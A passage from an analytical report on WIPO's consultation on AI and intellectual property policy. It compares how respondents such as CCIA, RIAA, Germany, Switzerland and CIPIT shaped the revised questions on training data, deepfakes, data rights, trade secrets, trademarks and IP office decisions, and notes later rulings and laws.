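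CCIA made the most detailed legal argument for allowing AI training on protected works without a license. American law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, and courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. CCIA relied mainly on rulings about Google's book search, the HathiTrust digital library and a plagiarism-detection service. In each case, the courts found that copying entire works into a database was fair use because the copies served a different purpose and did not replace the originals. CCIA concluded that copying for an AI database "never substitutes for the original works" and asked for a bright-line rule to permit it.

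"Never" was too strong even in 2020. A search engine provides information about books, whereas the program in the example produces songs that people might listen to instead of the ones it learned from. CCIA's precedents help least with AI that produces creative works, which was the explicit subject of the draft paper.

The News Media Alliance (2020), which represents more than 2,000 news organizations, wrote that technology companies could train AI on many news reports and produce a version of the news that depended on all of them but was not identical to any. Publishers could not easily detect this, and many relied on the same companies for readers. The Alliance believed that unlicensed training should already count as infringement in many countries.

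The Wikimedia Foundation, by contrast, thought training was unlikely to infringe, particularly if the result did not give audiences a competing way to consume the works. That qualification is closer to the Alliance's concern than to CCIA's bright-line rule. The Foundation also argued that copyright risk can lead to bias, because developers who fear lawsuits tend to train on old or freely licensed material. It noted that too few English books from before 1923 are by authors of color, and that books from that period associate women with a narrow range of jobs.

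Other groups that favor access focused on exceptions. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licenses, wanted any rules to preserve users' rights. Writing on its behalf, Vézina (2020) urged WIPO to "tread lightly" in *WIPO Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy*. IFLA (2020), the international library federation, told the July meeting that libraries needed an exception that works across borders and covers material they can legally access. Without one, a research project with partners in two countries could be lawful in one and not in the other. Knowledge Ecology International predicted that countries without exceptions would fall behind in AI, but thought some services might have to share their data in return.

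The News Media Alliance had asked for questions on market effect and on how promoting AI would affect the copyright industries. The Secretariat added neither to the training section of WIPO's revised paper, which still has a question about harm to AI development but none about harm to authors or publishers. RIAA had complained about this bias. A general question elsewhere in the copyright section, about balancing human creation against technological progress, comes closest to correcting it.

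The revised paper covers two other points that RIAA raised. RIAA had asked for questions about record keeping, and the paper now includes one on whether regulations should require logs of training data. RIAA had also objected that the draft ignored what happens after training, when parts of a song may reappear in the output. The revised paper includes questions on whether output similar to a training work would infringe copyright and, if so, who the infringer would be.

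The Secretariat also expanded the question about licensing to ask whether mandatory collective management societies would help. Such a society licenses many works at once and divides the fees among the owners, so the company would not have to negotiate 100,000 separate deals. Another new question is whether to limit the remedy to "equitable remuneration", which would let musicians demand payment but not stop the training. Knowledge Ecology International had suggested compulsory licenses for some areas. Payment without a right to refuse is an attractive compromise if musicians mainly want to be paid, but it doesn't help those who don't want a machine to imitate them at any price. Someone would also have to decide what one song in 100,000 is worth.

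The first major American rulings on generative AI depended on points that respondents had raised. In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. RIAA had raised the issue of lawful purchase in its remark about the reader who had bought the book. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Meta won mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge thought that authors with better evidence would often win.

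European courts have also had to decide whether a trained model contains copies. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model which does not store the pictures it learned from is not an infringing copy of them. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics its models had memorized were copies and that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who entered the prompts, which is one answer to the Secretariat's question about who infringes.

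The EU has chosen a weaker form of logging. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The summary must describe the main sources but need not list individual works, so a musician with one song in the training set may not find it there.

### Deepfakes

The draft paper's single item on deepfakes asked who should own the copyright in one, and whether the people depicted should receive equitable remuneration for the use of their likenesses and "performances". Drexl and colleagues objected that the Secretariat had not first asked whether a deepfake qualifies for copyright. They also wanted a clearer distinction between copyright and personality rights, which protect a person's name, image and voice. Switzerland thought the use of a likeness was purely a matter of personality rights.

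Suppose an advertiser uses AI to make an actor appear to recommend a brand of coffee. The copyright in the films and photographs used to make the deepfake usually belongs to studios and photographers, not to the actor. If copyright were the only protection, a studio might be able to sue, but the actor could not.

The Wikimedia Foundation agreed that copyright should not cover a likeness, since nobody's face is a creative work that they authored. It made an exception for copying a specific recorded performance, such as a dance, which the law may protect. It thought the technology made no difference, because a painter or an animator could copy the same face or dance by hand. The foundation was right about ownership, but it did not account for scale, because AI lets far more people afford a convincing forgery than could ever commission one made by hand.

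In the revised paper, the Secretariat replaced the single item with four questions, in this order: whether copyright is an appropriate way to regulate deepfakes at all, whether a deepfake should benefit from copyright, who should own that copyright, and whether the people depicted should be paid. The order largely meets the objection from Drexl and colleagues, and the first question allows for the Swiss view.

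But the revised question about payment begins "If deep fakes benefit from copyright", a condition that was not in the draft paper. Taken literally, this means an actor whose face appears in an advertiser's deepfake could be paid only if the deepfake had copyright protection, although the actor's face is equally valuable and the harm is the same either way. Payment is also the wrong remedy for someone who wants the video taken down. RIAA had asked the Secretariat to seek views on how deepfakes affect the person being "faked" and on the public's interest in authentic recordings, but neither subject became a question.

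American legislators have mostly addressed deepfakes outside copyright law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In July 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a broader federal law against unauthorized digital replicas, which would create a new right separate from copyright.

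In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright act to protect everyone, not only performers, against realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The right would belong to the person imitated and last until 50 years after their death. Under the proposal, the actor in the coffee advertisement could demand that the advertiser remove the video, whether or not anyone owned the copyright in it.

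## Rights in data, trademarks, trade secrets and decisions by IP offices

AI developers also train their systems on data that nobody wrote. Suppose a company runs 2,000 wind turbines whose sensors record vibration, temperature and power output every second. Those readings are valuable because they could be used to train a program to predict which bearing will fail next. But a measurement has no author and is not an invention, so neither copyright nor patent law covers it.

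### New rights in data

The company still has some control over the readings. If it keeps them confidential, it can take legal action against an employee who leaks them or a hacker who steals them. If it publishes a database, copyright may protect an original selection or arrangement, though not the readings themselves. Some jurisdictions, including the EU, also have a special right that protects substantial investment in compiling a database. In 2004 the EU's highest court limited this right to investment in collecting existing data, not creating new data, and it is debatable which of the two a sensor does.

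Otherwise, anyone who lawfully obtains a sensor reading can generally use it unless they have agreed not to. A competitor can also put the same sensors on its own turbines.

The WIPO Secretariat described most of this in the draft paper and then listed eight questions. The first was whether to create new rights in data or whether existing protection was enough. The other seven were about the reasons for any new rights, the form they might take and their effects, for example on the free flow of data.

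The EU and its member states objected to the Issues Paper's treatment of data in their joint reply, which the Council of the European Union reproduced. They complained, a little unfairly, that the Secretariat had not discussed the existing framework. They argued more convincingly that WIPO should ask "whether recognising ownership of data is justified" before asking who owns it.

Germany doubted that it was. In its comments, which WIPO published, it cited the Secretariat's remark that the world produces data "in increasingly abundant quantities" and concluded that people may already have enough reason to produce them. This argument is convincing for the turbine readings, because the company records them anyway to keep the turbines running. The argument is less convincing for data that are expensive to produce and have no other use, such as scans that radiologists label by hand to train a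 diagnostic program.

Germany also quoted a 2018 study in which Josef Drexl, a director of the Max Planck Institute, argued that open access should be the default because one firm's use of data does not use them up. Inventions and songs are not used up either, yet the law protects them, so this argument is not enough without the one about incentives.

Drexl and colleagues thought exclusive rights would probably hinder data sharing between competitors and along supply chains, and make it harder for new firms to enter a market. They preferred access rights for particular sectors, which might, for example, let an independent repair firm see a turbine's readings. They also wanted WIPO to ask whether database rights and trade secrets already deny too many people access to data, which they considered the most relevant question about access for an IP body.

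Knowledge Ecology International expected the lobbying for new rights to come from rent-seekers, firms that want to collect payments without producing anything more. If legislators created a right anyway, the group wanted it to entitle holders only to payment and to impose duties on them, such as letting people move their data elsewhere.

The European Commission had made the main economic case for a new right in 2017, when it proposed a "data producer's right" for companies that use connected devices. According to Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data*, the Commission hoped that legal certainty would let companies trade such data. It also wanted to help users against manufacturers, who often control the data in practice and can refuse to share them. Helping users is a good reason to give the turbine company access to its own readings if the manufacturer is withholding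 them, but a weaker reason to let the company keep everyone else out.

The European Writers' Council, which represents 150,000 authors, wanted people to have much stronger control over their personal data. In its response, *EWC to WIPO on AI* (2020), it argued that people should own the data they generate through their sleep, travel, purchases and reading. Companies sell such data, it wrote, and sometimes use them against the person when assessing credit or setting health insurance premiums. The Council wanted companies to ask for consent and suggested that they could pay for the data. It did not want an IP right and thought this kind of control belonged with personality rights.

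The Kenyan research center CIPIT wanted more control over data for a different reason. In its submission to WIPO, it described companies that collect data in poorer countries, build a product abroad and sell it back to them. It wanted data to have at least the status that treaties give plant genetic resources, which lets countries that supply seeds claim a share of the benefits. It also suggested that companies might need consent from the state as well as from the people concerned. Requiring state consent would give poorer countries some bargaining power, but it would also let a government block research it disliked.

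In the revised paper, the Secretariat reordered the first question to begin with whether current law is sufficient. It also put the reasons for a new right before the types of data that right might cover. It added two questions in case legislators create no new right. One is whether to amend existing laws "in favor of a stronger economic protection of data", which follows Germany's draft question almost word for word. The other is what else would let data producers decide who can use their non-personal data.

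Both additions are about giving data holders more control. Germany had also proposed asking whether contracts and technical locks already leave the public with too little access, and whether legislators should create access rights instead of IP rights, but the Secretariat did not use those questions. The revised list includes a question on how to balance protection against the free flow of data, but none about a right of access, which Germany and the institute both wanted to discuss.

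The EU has since chosen that option. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and pass them to someone else, such as a repair firm. It also excludes these data from the special database right. In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening the Act to include rules on reusing data held by public bodies (Osborne Clarke, 2025).

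### Trade secrets

Without a property right in data, companies rely heavily on secrecy. The draft paper mentioned secrecy only in passing, which Drexl and colleagues called an omission. They noted that companies use trade secrets alongside patents or instead of them, and that the United States, the EU and Japan had all recently reformed trade secret law. Outsiders also find it hard to work out how a machine-learning system operates, which makes secrecy more attractive.

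The Secretariat added a section with seven questions. According to its introduction, secrecy encourages companies to invest in data and AI and lets them share information with chosen partners under an agreement. But it also makes it harder for others to find out why a system produced a particular result.

This hardly matters for the turbines, but it matters a great deal if a judge uses a program to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The Secretariat asks whether a social or ethical interest should override trade secrets, and whether to limit any exception to areas such as judicial decisions. It also asks about evidence and ways of preserving confidentiality. One way would be to let an independent expert examine the program without publishing it. This would harm the developer far less than full disclosure, although the defendant would have to trust the expert.

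An exception to trade secret protection might not be enough to make developers disclose their algorithms. IFLA, the library federation, reported that some organizations had cited copyright as a reason not to share algorithms with the people those algorithms affected. A developer that could no longer rely on trade secrecy might do the same.

The first question in the new section is whether the law strikes the right balance between protecting innovation and "the legitimate interests of third parties". It closely resembles a comment by Germany, which had written that trade secret law could help strike such a balance for data. The Secretariat extended the point to algorithms.

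Switzerland proposed seven questions about trade secrets in the comments published by WIPO, but the revised paper includes none of them. This is a loss, because several concerned how AI changes the legal test for a trade secret. For example, Switzerland asked which information is still secret when AI can uncover so much. If a rival's program can work out a flaw in a company's turbines from public figures on power output, a court may have to decide whether the flaw was ever a secret. Switzerland also asked who owns a trade secret that an AI generated.

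### Trademarks, competition and designs

The draft paper had no trademark section either. Trademark law depends on what people notice and remember. If one company sells a coffee called Belvana and another starts selling one called Belvano, a court would ask whether an ordinary shopper, who remembers the first name imperfectly, might confuse the two. It would compare how the names look and sound and what they mean.

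Suppose the shopper tells a smart speaker to order coffee, and the assistant picks Belvano because its maker paid for the top position. Belvana's maker may have lost a sale, but nobody confused the two names. If the shopper asks for Belvana and the assistant mishears, the assistant has confused the names, and only their sound matters. Switzerland had predicted that similar-sounding names would become a bigger problem as more people used smart speakers.

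At the November 2020 session, as CIPIT reported, Tiki Dare of the International Trademark Association asked who the average consumer would be if a refrigerator did its own shopping. Another speaker, Lee Curtis, was less worried, pointing out that trademark law had adapted to the move from shopkeepers to supermarkets and then to the internet and social media. The shopkeeper is a useful comparison because customers once asked for coffee over the counter and took what they were given. However, an AI assistant can choose for millions of households rather than one neighborhood.

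The Secretariat's new section has six questions. One, on who is responsible for an AI's actions "when recommendations include infringing products", matches the Swiss comments word for word. The part of the section's introduction on how assistants and search engines shape what people buy also follows the Swiss text closely. Another question, on the functions of trademarks, closely follows Drexl and colleagues.

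Such close matches suggest, but don't prove, that the Secretariat worked from these two submissions. Another respondent may have sent the same wording, as Germany did with parts of the institute's reply, or both texts may have drawn on an earlier one.

The EU's highest court has since partly answered the question of responsibility. In December 2022, in the shoemaker Christian Louboutin's case against Amazon, it held that a marketplace may itself be using a trademark when it advertises another seller's infringing goods, if a reasonably observant shopper would think the marketplace was selling them. The test still relies on human perception, so it would be hard to apply to the refrigerator.

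The Secretariat did not adopt the Swiss questions about market power. Switzerland had asked whether the law should stop brands from paying to appear first in an assistant's suggestions, or whether labelling sponsored suggestions would be enough. These questions are directly relevant to the Belvano order, where the complaint is about paid placement, not confusion.

The EU and Germany had both requested a section on competition, where these questions would have fitted well. The EU wanted the section to cover competition law, which deals with market power among other things. Germany wanted it to cover unfair competition, because it thought competition law was more flexible when technology changes quickly. WIPO instead spread its questions across several sections.

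Most of those questions concern unfair competition. The trademark section, for example, includes the questions of whether AI raises unfair competition issues and whether the IP system should address them. None of the questions directly addresses whether control of data or of a popular assistant gives a few companies too much power, although this was probably the more important issue.

Designs received little attention. Germany mentioned reports that AI had produced millions of variations on a single product design, and asked why the law should reward something so easy to make. It added that most EU design offices check very little before registering a design, so requiring applicants to name a human designer could be an empty formality. The Secretariat increased the number of design questions from two to four to cover the use of protected designs to train AI and the treatment of unregistered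 designs, but did not ask about AI generating designs in large numbers. One of the new questions calls the unauthorized use of designs an infringement of copyright, apparently because the text was copied from the copyright section. The wording remains in the version that WIPO republished in 2026.

### Decisions by IP offices

IP offices mostly use AI to help their staff with tasks such as translation and logo searches. Some also use it in examining trademarks and answering applicants. Even a search tool can affect decisions, because if it misses a similar logo, the examiner may register a trademark that the office should have refused.

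The draft paper had two questions about AI making decisions on applications to IP offices. One was how to ensure accountability for these decisions, and the other was whether to change the law "to facilitate decision-making by AI applications". Neither was about whether AI should make such decisions.

The revised list begins with that question, and the second is which types of decision would be suitable. The accountability question now also covers the principles that an office's AI should follow. The legislation question covers both making AI decisions easier and dealing with their consequences. The fifth question is whether existing appeal procedures are adequate. This matters because an applicant can properly challenge a refusal only if the office can explain it.

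France's IP office had proposed more specific questions (INPI, 2020). It asked whether a decision should state that the office had used AI, how much the AI had contributed and which data it had processed. It also asked whether disclosure should be required however small the AI's role was. Such a rule would cover the search tool that missed the logo.

INPI wondered whether rules on IP offices' use of AI in decisions should apply to public administration in general. The EU thought they should at least be part of that wider debate. This is sensible, because someone refused a trademark needs much the same safeguards as someone refused a building permit, including reasons for the decision and a way to appeal.

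Under the international patent system, one office searches for earlier inventions and others can rely on its report. CIPIT wrote that many national offices rely entirely on these reports because they lack the capacity to do the work themselves. If an AI examined the application and made a mistake, all of these offices could repeat it. CIPIT therefore wanted the first office to disclose which steps the AI had carried out. The revised question on accountability mentions transparency but not this problem.

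In October 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office began a pilot in which an AI tool searches for earlier publications before an examiner takes up the application. The applicant receives a list of up to ten results, so the use of AI is at least visible, and a human still decides. Australia went further in 2018, before WIPO published the draft paper, with a law that allows the head of its patent office to have computer programs make decisions.

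### The technology gap between countries

CIPIT argued that most of the questions in the draft paper came too early, because poorer countries first needed working institutions, digital infrastructure and trained staff. It wrote that whether an AI can be an inventor mattered less to these countries because they were often "the consumers of the inventions". It wanted any future treaty to let countries choose which provisions to adopt.

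Other respondents thought the draft neglected development. Research ICT Africa (2020), a South African think tank, cited the Development Agenda, a set of 45 recommendations that WIPO's member states adopted in 2007. South Centre (2020), an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, wanted WIPO to apply the Agenda throughout the paper.

The draft paper had one question about the gap in AI capacity, which was what IP policy could do to reduce it. CIPIT later complained in *Intellectual Property (IP) & Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the revised paper had "no revisions or additions" on this issue, but the Secretariat had added a second question, about how countries "of similar technological development" could cooperate.

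Still, CIPIT had good reason to be disappointed. The Secretariat left its introduction to the section unchanged, and cooperation between countries at a similar level of development brings little technology or money from richer countries to poorer ones. The new question also does not mention institutions or infrastructure.

CIPIT also reported that nobody had raised the capacity of patent offices at the July 2020 session, where the handling of patent applications naming an AI as inventor seemed likely to become a priority. A Nigerian participant, Ayokunle Adetuala, observed that offices in the global south had not yet received any such applications. A year later, South Africa granted the patent naming DABUS as inventor without examining the invention, which suggests that inventorship and the capacity of patent offices are harder to separate than either side had assumed.

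The November session did cover capacity. Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri, who had written CIPIT's submission, argued that innovators in poorer countries build on technology from richer ones, so strict IP rules could cut them off from it. According to CIPIT, other speakers proposed training courses, staff exchanges and an online forum for experts. Andrey Sekretov of the Eurasian Patent Office suggested that WIPO give its trained AI models to partner offices.

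WIPO has since moved in this direction. *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* reports that WIPO's AI Infrastructure Interchange has operated since April 2026 and that AI tools for examining applications are in development. Shared tools would save small offices a lot of money. But CIPIT had warned that models trained elsewhere could produce biased results unless offices adapted them with local data. Many small offices lack the skilled staff to do this.
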